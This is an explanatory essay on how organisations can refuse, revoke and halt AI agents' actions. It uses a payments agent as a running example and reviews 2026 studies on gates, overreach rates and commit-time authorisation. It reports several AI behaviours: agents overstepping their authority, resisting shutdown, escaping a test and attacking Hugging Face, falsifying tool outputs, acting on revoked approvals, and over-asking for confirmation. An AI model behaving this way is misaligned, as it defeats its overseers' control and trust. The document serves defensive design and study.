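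Holding an action at a gate is not always the safe choice. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the toxic gas release it was meant to avoid, so operators have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. Before choosing what a gate does when nobody responds, its designers need to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from acting late.

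These cases require changing the premise. The people responsible for a grid cannot prevent each wrong action, but they can decide what the machine may do alone, build in limits, and withdraw it if it performs badly. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that a principal who could have taken precautions earlier can owe others an explanation, even without a chance to catch the particular harm. Owing an explanation is different from deserving blame, and they leave open who should pay compensation.

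Few office tasks are as urgent as grid balancing. An invoice due in 30 days can wait an hour for an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for real-time intervention before irreversible actions, and suggests reducing the delay by letting the agent continue with work that does not depend on the held action. The payments agent could process the rest of Monday's invoices while one waits for approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly calls for stricter safeguards for executing a trade or deleting a database than for drafting an email.

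### Why an agent should not be its own off switch

The argument so far establishes that the powers must exist, but not where they should be located. One option is to train the model to respect them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes training agents to leave authority over agreements, commitments and project priorities with their users, while working freely within an approved mandate. This training can work where no gate exists; for example, it might lead an agent to notice that an ordinary email would commit the company to a contract.

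*Norms at a Price* (2026) objects that nobody can certify such a disposition, because a model that complies only when it is likely to be caught can behave as well under observation as one that always complies. Relying on the disposition also leaves the final decision to the model wherever nobody is watching. The paper concedes that some norms, such as those against misleading framing, are too open-ended to list as rules and may require something like a disposition.

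Perez identifies the harness, which carries out the model's requests, as a more dependable place to put a stop. The harness is conventional software, so revoking its credential or cutting its connection works whatever the model produces. Telling the model to allow a shutdown is much less reliable. In one set of experiments that Perez cites, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers put that instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's messages.

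An agent that is too willing to stop can also be dangerous. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Even a cooperative agent needs an external check on who is giving the order.

In each of these cases, one fault can affect both the action and the check on it. An agent that misreads an invoice may also judge that the payment needs no approval, and an agent that breaks rules may also falsify the evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation found agents altering what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) concludes that enforcement should be mechanical and should not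 rely on an agent's cooperation or self-monitoring. Treating agents as an engineering reliability problem, DeBardeleben similarly concludes that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver, and that the means of stopping it should lie outside the agent.

Hugging Face's response to the same attack shows an outside control working. According to Perez, about 700 agents that had escaped from a test took part in the attack, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face needed no help from the agents or OpenAI, although the agents had compromised some of its systems by then.

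Controls outside the agent can fail too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. An agent that can edit its own gate, or find the password to it, creates a similar weakness.

Software also cannot determine who is entitled to give it orders. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes a principal's power to revoke an agent's mandate from an owner's power to shut the agent down. If the wholesaler rents its agent from a vendor, the finance manager can end the agent's right to make payments, but perhaps only the vendor can shut it down. The wholesaler needs to know who holds each power before an emergency.

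Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that the authority and the technical means to stop an AI system are both often missing. Two language models coded the incidents, and the analysis found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to order it, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out.

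Since a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California has come to require refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. The wholesaler could likewise let any clerk request a hold on a payment and let one named manager or a deputy impose it.

The table applies this reasoning to the wholesaler. The controls in the middle column need to work even when the model does not do its part.

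| Power | The model | Controls outside the model | Named people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines a payment that looks wrong | The gate blocks payments that break the rules | The finance manager sets the rules |
| Revocation | Stops using authority it has lost | The bank rejects the old credential | The manager or deputy withdraws authority |
| Interruption | Leaves its work in good order | The host system halts the agent | An operator on duty orders the halt |
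| Escalation | Points out doubtful cases | The gate holds the payment until an answer arrives | Someone with authority over the payment decides |
| Auditing | Gives its reasons | The harness and the bank record what happened | Someone outside the payments team examines the records |

### When the agent far exceeds its overseers

People's authority may mean little if they cannot understand what they are authorising. Rost compares a hypothetical superintelligent system that holds public authority with existing institutions such as central banks. Legislators may not understand a central bank's reasoning, but they can still question its leaders, replace them and see whether inflation is on target. If one check is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that when an agent is far more capable than its overseers, these checks weaken together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to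 judge its performance.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent starts to negotiate complex financing deals that the finance manager cannot follow. The manager then could not sensibly approve a deal, decide a case the agent escalates or learn much from the audit trail. The manager would still formally have all three powers, but Rost holds that a formal override is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

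Rost's main case is much more extreme than a payments agent, but Rost expects checks to fail together wherever the capability gap grows faster than people's tools for understanding the system. Spending caps and credential revocation should hold up better than some other powers because they work even if nobody understands the agent's reasoning, though a capable enough agent could get around them. The manager would also still need some way to tell when to revoke a credential.

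Rost suggests restricting such an agent to areas where people can judge it by its results. This is not enough for irreversible actions, because the results arrive after the commitment point. The wholesaler would have to limit the agent to deals whose terms someone else can check before signing, even if the agent could negotiate better deals without that limit.

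## Refusing an unauthorised action

Suppose the payments agent reads an invoice for €14,000, which is above the finance manager's limit of €10,000. The agent's model could decline to request the transfer. If the model requests it anyway, a gate could compare the amount with the limit and block the request before it reaches the bank. Or the gate could hold the payment and send it for approval to the manager, who rejects it.

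The model, the gate or the manager can each keep the money in the account. The model can do so only if it detects the problem. The gate needs a written rule, and every payment has to pass through the gate. The manager has to see the request in time and understand it.

People approve many actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, and 12 of these 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants who wrote standing rules beforehand blocked only 40%, mostly because they set the rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the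 excessive actions they were asked about. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because nothing real was at stake and the 30 of 34 participants who approved an unrequested call to the airport arguably authorised it.

### Requests to the model and constraints on the effect

An instruction in a prompt, such as "never pay more than €10,000", is one of many inputs that influence the model's next output, along with the invoice, the emails and everything else the model reads. The instruction makes an oversized payment less likely, but the bank will still accept one if the model submits it. A gate checks each transfer and blocks any that exceeds the limit, regardless of what the model has read or written.

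*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that a company can state a gate's guarantee as a set of permitted actions, but must measure the value of model-dependent safeguards again for each new model. A gate still needs testing because it can miss some actions it should block. In simulated robot trials reported in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), an external gate intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

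*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested an agent in episodes designed to provoke forbidden tool calls. When the agent had not seen the policy, it made these calls in over 98% of episodes. Putting the policy in the prompt cut this to between 13% and 15%, which is still far too high for bank transfers. Using another model to check the proposed calls was not much better, as the three existing models tested let through 10% to 17% of the violations.

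*NOMOS* (2026) instead turns written policies into gates that check each call without consulting a model. No attacks succeeded on banking tasks with planted malicious instructions. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks, about eight percentage points less than without the gate. The test was small, so the true drop could be zero or more than twice as large.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please region" for cases where a rule is left to a prompt even though software could enforce it. The €10,000 limit would fall in that region if it appeared only in the prompt. A rule against flattering suppliers has no exact definition, so a company has to rely on a model to apply it and accept some errors.

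### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill published *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study of what agents do when no gate stops them. They expanded 44 documented cases of overreach into 286 tasks across ten areas, including finance, healthcare and software development.

Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that would exceed the instruction. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any listed action, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has overstepped, even if it also finds the correct fix.

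The team ran every task with four models: GLM 5.3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It tried all four at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completing the task was no evidence that an agent had stayed within its authority.

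| Comparison | Share of runs with overreach |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest of the 24 configurations | 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 26.6% (GLM 5.3) |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Overreach that would cause direct harm, and overreach that would not | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Planted malicious instructions and ordinary pressures | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before completing the task, and did not | 14.0% and 21.6% |

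Ordinary pressures included a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and a colleague without authority who made an extra action sound urgent. Defences against attackers would not address these pressures. The difference between harmful and harmless overreach was not statistically significant, so a company should not assume that an agent becomes much more careful when the stakes rise. The study did not separate reversible from irreversible actions.

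Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, but this does not show that asking was the cause. The simulated user also answered reliably and was written to refuse anything out of scope, unlike Yan's participants. Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent asked the user a question, it first asked after it had already taken an unauthorised action.

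The team built the tasks around known failures and left the forbidden action available in each one, so the 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. But they counted only the listed actions, so they may have missed other overreach. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate, 19.51%, for harmless requests to coding agents. Its scenarios were also designed to elicit overreach, so the close match may be a coincidence.

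The studies differ on how much the harness matters. The average rates for the three harnesses that Zhang and colleagues tested were all between 18.1% and 19.7%. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which the paper classed as permissive, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which it classed as asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks. One likely explanation for the different findings is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept every forbidden path open, while Qu and colleagues compared products with different policies on when to proceed. Those products also differ in other ways, so asking first may not account for all of the gap between them.

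Qu and colleagues also tested how much stating the agent's scope in the prompt helps. On 76 paired tasks, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never exceeded its scope when the prompt stated it, but did in 17.1% of tasks when the prompt left it out. In a larger and more varied set of tasks, the difference was 2.6 percentage points.

### Stopping when the agent knows too little

An agent may lack the information it needs to act safely even when no clear rule forbids the action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that developers encourage agents to proceed anyway, and call the result "compliance bias". Many benchmarks score only the final state, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. An agent that stops to ask may score zero, the same score some web benchmarks give an agent that leaks a credit card number.

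Their alternative is "informed abstention". The agent pauses before its next action, names what is missing and takes a defined step to resolve it. For the payments agent, there are three situations where this applies:

- An invoice does not identify the account to pay, so the agent asks for that detail.
- The agent cannot tell whether an earlier transfer went through, so it makes one limited check and hands the matter to a person if the answer is still unclear.
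- Nobody has approved a commitment that needs specific approval, so the agent states what it is about to do and waits.

Refusing actions leaves some work unfinished. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models, all now superseded, on 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server administration. The agent should have paused in 120 tasks and gone ahead in the other 24, where the user had already given explicit approval. For three of the models, the table shows the share of hazardous actions stopped, followed by the share of approved tasks completed.

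| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks when the agent calls a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 approved tasks. It repeatedly requested confirmation that the user had already given. Checks in the surrounding software stopped more of the hazardous actions and let GPT-4o complete 22 of the approved tasks. But the same checks reduced Llama's completed tasks from 22 to 18.

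The experiment does not isolate the effect of the checks, because in that condition the researchers also told the model not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That instruction may account for some of the recovered work. There were only 24 approved tasks, so each one changes the result by about four percentage points.

If the payments agent wrongly paused on a quarter of 200 valid payments, staff would have to deal with 50 needless interruptions. This is a good reason to require the agent to abstain at commitment points and let it make reasonable guesses in drafts, where mistakes are easy to correct.

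### The gap between check and use

A gate with the right rule can still let a forbidden payment through if something changes after the check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves a result about when it can occur.

In Fernandez's model, an agent proposes an action a while the system is in state s, and the action is either admissible in that state or not. A decision function D(s, a) returns allow, refuse or escalate, and a transition function T(s, a) gives the new state if the action runs. Other events can happen between the decision and the transition in a "split" system, where they are separate steps, but not in an "atomic" system, where they form one indivisible step.

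The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, every split system has a possible sequence of events in which an inadmissible action goes through. An atomic system has no such sequence. Suppose the wholesaler's gate forbids paying an invoice twice, and the agent proposes to pay one for €8,400:

| Time | Event | State of the invoice | Is the agent's payment admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:20:00 | The gate checks the invoice and records "allow" | Unpaid | Yes |
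| 11:20:01 | A clerk pays the same invoice by hand | Paid | No |
| 11:20:02 | The harness acts on the recorded "allow" and releases the transfer | Paid twice | No |

The gate applied its rule correctly to the state it read, but the transfer ran in a different state, s*, and produced T(s*, a). A second check just before release would shorten the gap, but the clerk's payment could still fall between that check and the transfer. Giving the gate more data does not help either, because that data can also change after the gate reads it.

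The theorem assumes that some event outside the gate's control can make an allowed action inadmissible, that this event can occur at any point between decision and execution, and that the gate cannot foresee it. The proof needs the allowed action and the one that becomes inadmissible to be the same, as they are in the payments example, but Fernandez's formal conditions do not quite require this. If the agent were the only one able to pay invoices and handled them one at a time, the sequence in the table could not happen.

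The wholesaler could close this gap in its accounting database. One indivisible operation would mark the invoice as "being paid" only if it was still unpaid, and the mark would stay until the bank confirmed the transfer. The clerk would then see that the invoice was already being paid. This works only if every payment goes through the database, so a clerk who pays on the bank's website would bypass it.

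Fernandez counts locks and database transactions of this kind as ways to build an atomic boundary. The theorem is therefore less surprising, because any repair that fully works counts as atomic by definition. It is still a useful warning about common tools, since Fernandez classes Amazon's cloud permission system and several popular policy engines as split. The only fully atomic system in the comparison is Fernandez's own protocol.

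Even after a held payment is escalated and a manager approves it, the invoice may change or someone may withdraw the approval before the payment is made. The system must therefore check the current state and execute the payment in one step.

The theorem does not establish how often such sequences happen, how to build an atomic boundary across two organisations, or whether the rules are good. Fernandez accepts that split systems are reasonable where a company needs only a high probability of correct enforcement. But the opportunity for error is common. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 realistic agent tasks and found a possible gap between check and use in 56. In one set of tests, combining the two steps into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Using this with two other defences reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability only from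 12% to 8%. In the earlier example of the fraudster's bank details, the gap between the employee's approval and the release of the payment was twenty minutes.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Even an atomic gate enforces only the rules someone thought to write. This is a serious problem for gates that work from a list of forbidden actions, because an agent may find a harmful action that is not on the list. A list of permitted actions avoids much of the problem. If the gate allows transfers only to accounts on file, the company does not have to foresee every other place the money could go. But the gate will also block legitimate work that nobody listed.

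A list of permitted actions cannot prevent harm from an action on the list. For example, an agent permitted to pay invoices might pay a supplier's false invoice for €9,000 if it comes with a matching order and delivery note. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* concedes that its gate cannot stop manipulation within permitted actions if no person can recognise it either.

Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. For example, the agent could pay the €14,000 invoice in two parts of €7,000, each under the limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) therefore proposes rules for whole sequences as well as single steps. In its example, an institution lets an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both in the same workflow. As with rules for single steps, someone still has to think of these rules.

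The objection is therefore right that gates alone are not enough. The model may identify an invoice as odd for a reason no rule covers, and a manager may know that the supplier stopped trading last month. Their refusals are less dependable than a gate's, but they can cover cases that its rules omit. The company can then write new rules for some of those cases.

### What a good refusal leaves behind

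A good refusal leaves no partial effect. This is automatic in Fernandez's model, where a refused action does not change the state. But real tasks have several steps, and the gate may refuse only the last. Suppose the agent enters a fraudster's bank details in the supplier file and the gate then blocks the payment because it exceeds €10,000. The false details remain, so next week's smaller payment would go to the fraudster's account, which is now the one on file. The company needs to discard the earlier change as well, or check the whole task before any of it takes effect. In Armesto and Kolb's example of a travel agent, the software releases its hold on an air fare if nobody resolves the request for approval.

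The refusal should also state a reason, such as "This payment is €4,000 over the limit", rather than just "request denied", so that the manager has something to decide. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests, Llama 3.1 8B without a policy named the missing condition in only 49% of its refusals. The software checks did so every time, because the researchers built the reason into the response. A recorded reason also helps staff distinguish a refusal from a crash. However, an agent may use the reason to get around the rule, for example by splitting the payment, so the gate should add up all payments against the same invoice.

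Finally, the agent should have a permitted alternative. Armesto and Kolb suggest letting an agent draft a message without sending it, or hold a fare without buying the ticket. The payments agent could prepare the €14,000 transfer, leave it for the manager to release, and continue with the next invoice. The only delay is then the time the manager takes to decide on that payment.

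## Revoking authority before it is used

Suppose the payments agent reads the finance manager's approval of an €8,400 transfer at 11:00, and the manager withdraws the approval at 11:10. The withdrawal changes an entry in the approval system, but the agent may never check that entry again. The revocation works only if the transfer fails when the agent tries to release it at 11:20.

Revoking an agent's authority is different from halting the agent. An agent that loses its authority to pay can still match invoices to orders, and a halted agent can leave behind work that other software finishes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit, a remote worker can still read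 the message and turn the reservation into a lasting effect.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that revocation prevents new uses of authority but does not erase a purchase or promise that the other side has already accepted. Suppose a purchasing agent, acting within its authority, orders 200 chairs and loses that authority ten minutes later. It can't order more chairs, but the company still owes the seller for the first 200. Cancelling the order is a new action that requires authority. A company that withdraws all of an agent's authority at once should therefore make sure a person can cancel the agent's orders.

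What revocation can still prevent depends on how far an operation has gone, as Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). For a payment, the stages look like this:

| How far the payment has gone | What withdrawing authority can do | What remains for the company to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has prepared the transfer | Prevent it, if the harness or the bank checks authority again | Discard the draft |
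| The transfer is in the company's queue | Prevent it, if the program that empties the queue checks authority again | Remove the transfer if the program makes no such check |
| The bank has executed the transfer | Nothing | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money |

### Acting on an old approval

Many services already refuse a write if the record has changed since the agent read it. This check misses a revocation, because revoking an approval does not change the record. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release, after which the release's owner revokes the only approval. The files and their destination have not changed, so the check passes and the service publishes the release.

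Queues worsen the problem by lengthening the wait between approval and effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes numbering each state of an agent's authority. If a trading agent's order enters a queue under state 41 and the agent's trading limit then falls, the current state becomes 42. Software at the end of the queue can compare the two numbers and reject the order. Shajari's prototype rejected an outdated order before it reached a simulated broker, but the tests did not cover a change in authority during the final write.

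Failures of this kind have reached real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. Cursor, for instance, showed users a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, the product still relied on an approval after something had changed. OpenClaw would run an approved script even after someone had rewritten it, and in another case it ran a queued action after the policy had become stricter. Only that last case resembles the finance manager's revocation. The collection cannot show how common these flaws are, and 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw.

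LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also carries out an approved call without checking whether the approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro ran 23 tests in which an owner changed a relevant fact while a call was waiting for approval. LangChain applied all 28 pending writes, though none was still authorized. The model was not called between the change and the write, so a more careful model could not have prevented these writes.

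### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation. A service may apply an effect only if at least one complete, current justification covers that exact effect at the moment of commit. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What must be true at commit | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A trusted source has permitted this exact effect and has not withdrawn the permission | The manager's approval of the transfer still stands |
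| Premises | The facts on which the permission depends still hold | The supplier file is the version the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The delivery check has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the permitted effect in its target, operation and content | The transfer sends €8,400 to the approved account |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the line of work behind the request | Monday's payment run is still active |

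Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the type of action determines whether it also requires the other three claims. Each claim comes from a source that the policy designates as trusted for that fact, such as the approval system for the grant and the supplier database for the version of the file. The agent can pass along a reference to a justification, but it cannot issue or alter the claims in the justification.

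One valid approval is enough, even if another has lapsed. If a manager and the finance director have separately approved an €8,400 transfer, the payment can go ahead after the manager withdraws approval. A manager who wants to stop a payment therefore has to find every approval that covers it, or cancel the payment run.

### Two current facts that authorise nothing

All the evidence must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with an agent trying to update a support ticket. An approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8. The approver gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

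| Justification | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? | Does it authorise the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Approval 3 combined with version 8 | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody gave this approval |

A service that checks separately for a live approval and a current version will find both and apply the update. Both findings are correct, but the live approval doesn't cover a change to version 8, because the only person who approved that change has withdrawn their approval.

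The error comes down to the order of two conditions. Let C be the set of justifications offered for an effect, and let H(J, k) mean that justification J contains valid evidence of kind k. Commit-time authorisation requires that

there is a J in C such that H(J, k) holds for every required k.

The faulty check requires only that

for every required k, there is a J in C such that H(J, k) holds.

The second condition allows each piece of evidence to come from a different justification. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every claim to be labeled with the justification it belongs to. When Santos-Grueiro removed that requirement from the LangChain version of the check, a mixed justification passed. This case was constructed, and none of the 17 advisories involved such a mixture.

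The same mistake could send money to a fraudster. Suppose the manager approves a payment to the account number in a supplier's file, and someone then changes that number. A deputy approves payment to the new account, becomes suspicious and withdraws that approval. The manager's approval of the original account is still in force, so a service that combined it with the account number now in the file would pay the new account.

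### Checking in the same step as the write

The sink has to check the justification and make the write in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the gap between check and use that Fernandez describes remains. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, first looks for a complete justification and rejects requests that lack one early. The sink then checks current authority again as part of the write.

In one set of tests, the agent's software reread both the approval and the ticket just before writing the update. This caught approvals that an owner had already withdrawn. But in all 15 runs where an owner withdrew approval after that check, the update went through.

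CommitGate added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, depending on the setting, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The difference therefore measures the delay from this particular software and excludes most of the time that checking at commit takes. The whole path, including communication between an approval service and a ticket service, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible for an invoice payment.

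### What agents do when authority changes

A check at the sink would matter less if agents reliably noticed that they had lost their authority. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a service. The prompt told the agent to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, an owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status.

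The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorised change when no gate was in place. Each condition had 36 runs, but Anthropic's API refused some of Claude Fable 5's requests, so that model's figures cover only the runs it answered.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
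| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

Carelessness can explain only part of the high numbers without a signal, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change. In the other 14, its ordinary reading tools could have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed eight of those tasks without authority and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed nine.

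Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen, a much smaller model, often sent its final write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because that model nearly always used it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in only a third of runs. A company that revokes authority should therefore notify the agent rather than count on it to ask. The company still needs the check at the sink, because a revocation can come after the last message the agent reads.

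A second experiment used the coding agent OpenHands to fix two old bugs in a software library and publish the result. In some runs, the owner silently revoked the agent's permission to publish to production after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, all 12 revoked production writes by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through. When it also checked the permission, none of the 12 went through, while all 12 authorised writes in a separate set of runs succeeded.

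Those totals follow almost directly from what the service checked, so the agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 cases, they published to a staging site they had separate permission to use, as instructed if they lost production approval. In the other case, the agent stopped. This suggests that revocation need not waste the agent's work if the company provides an authorised alternative. The two weaker models rarely finished these tasks under any condition, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

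Standard benchmarks can miss an agent's failure to respect a revocation. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of agents that handle requests from simulated customers. When the permission was revoked just before the first change, four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the fifth did so once. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 13 of these runs full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

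### Revocation across services

A service can check an approval and make a write in one step if it controls both records. The wholesaler's approval system and its bank belong to different organisations, so neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a single-use permission that names the exact effect and expires after a short time. The approval service issues it only if the approval is still valid, and the system making the write uses it up in the same step.

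Revoking the approval does not cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and the clocks of the approval service and the sink are each within ε of the correct time, the sink can use the reservation for at most τ + 2ε after it is issued. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and a clock error of up to half a second, the limit is 31 seconds. The clock error counts twice because the approval service's clock may be half a second fast, which sets the expiry too late, while the sink's clock is half a second slow, so the sink enforces the expiry too late. If the manager revokes the approval immediately after the service issues the reservation, the agent could still make the payment almost 31 seconds later.

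A shorter lifetime narrows this window but makes some valid actions fail. On cloud machines, 95% to 97% of reservations for separate records completed within a tenth of a second, and nearly all did within three-tenths. But when 16 workers shared one process on a desktop computer, almost none completed within a tenth of a second. If authority has to end immediately, the approval service must be able to cancel reservations, or both services must coordinate the commit.

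*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares access tokens that expire after about five minutes with tokens that a service must validate online at each use. With expiry alone, an agent can keep acting for up to about five minutes after its token is revoked. The paper treats the delay of an online check as acceptable in most cases, which seems right for irreversible actions.

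A revocation can also reach a service without taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways, each with its own copy of an agent's authority. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The team then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still confirmed and stored every revocation, so the revocations appeared to the sender to have worked. Its four gateways kept accepting requests, and 112 of 225 calls made lasting changes after the revocation.

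The share was close to half because the team assigned about half of the calls to the disconnected gateways, so it does not predict how often real systems fail. The result does show that a delivery receipt is poor evidence of revocation. Liu and colleagues would declare a revocation complete only when every known gateway has confirmed that it now denies the agent, and separate records show that no forbidden effect occurred during a set period. After revoking the payments agent's credential, the wholesaler could check the bank's own records as well as the message confirming that the bank received the request.

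A gateway that is cut off cannot receive messages, so its designers must decide beforehand how it will behave without current information. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci writes that most systems continue when they cannot complete a check, and argues that they should normally deny the action instead. Bucci allows exceptions for emergencies and safety-critical systems if the designers justify them. Even in a well-connected system, a request sent at the same moment as a revocation may go through before the revocation takes effect.

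### What the guarantee depends on

Commit-time authorisation depends on three assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

The first is that the sources of evidence are honest and accurate. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the component that looked up current facts falsely reported that old evidence was still valid. The initial check passed in all three systems, and every change that followed was unauthorised.

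The policy must also list every fact that matters. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a similar check at the moment of commit. When the changes involved facts that the check covered, it stopped all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. On a broader set of attacks written by other researchers, some of which exploited facts outside its policy, it let through invalid effects in 25% of 2,560 cases.

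Adding more facts to the policy can block harmless actions. In nine harmless cases, Santos-Grueiro changed something unrelated to the agent's action, such as another action's approval. The agent's action went through in all nine when the evidence was tied to that action, but in none when it was tied to the state of the whole service. If the wholesaler tied each approval to the entire supplier database, correcting one supplier's telephone number would invalidate every pending payment.

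Finally, every protected effect must pass through the sink that makes the check. If the agent finds a spare credential, as PocketOS's agent did, it may still be able to pay even when the approval system shows that the manager revoked its authority.

### Who can withdraw authority alone

Someone must also be able to start the revocation. Bucci notes that current systems for managing permissions rarely record whether the person who delegated authority can still withdraw it. If the finance manager falls seriously ill, the bank gets no notice that nobody is supervising the agent. An expiry date gives some protection because it ends the agent's authority even if nobody acts.

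A healthy and attentive supervisor may still lack the power to revoke authority alone. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) models a team of AI agents whose supervisor can grant them autonomy, meaning permission to commit changes without a signature each time. Granting autonomy requires the whole team's agreement. The supervisor can withdraw it without any agent's consent, but only if the rules governing its own decisions allow that change. Gopinath used a proof checker to verify an example in which those rules allow no changes, so the supervisor can never withdraw autonomy.

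An ordinary company can block revocation by accident. Suppose the wholesaler requires two managers to sign any change to the agent's permissions. The rule makes sense for granting new powers, but it also prevents one manager from removing a power while the other is on holiday. Gopinath says that to guarantee withdrawal, designers must either prove that the rules allow it whenever it should be available, or create a separate revocation procedure and verify that it works. The wholesaler could let the manager or a deputy withdraw authority alone and still require two signatures to restore it.

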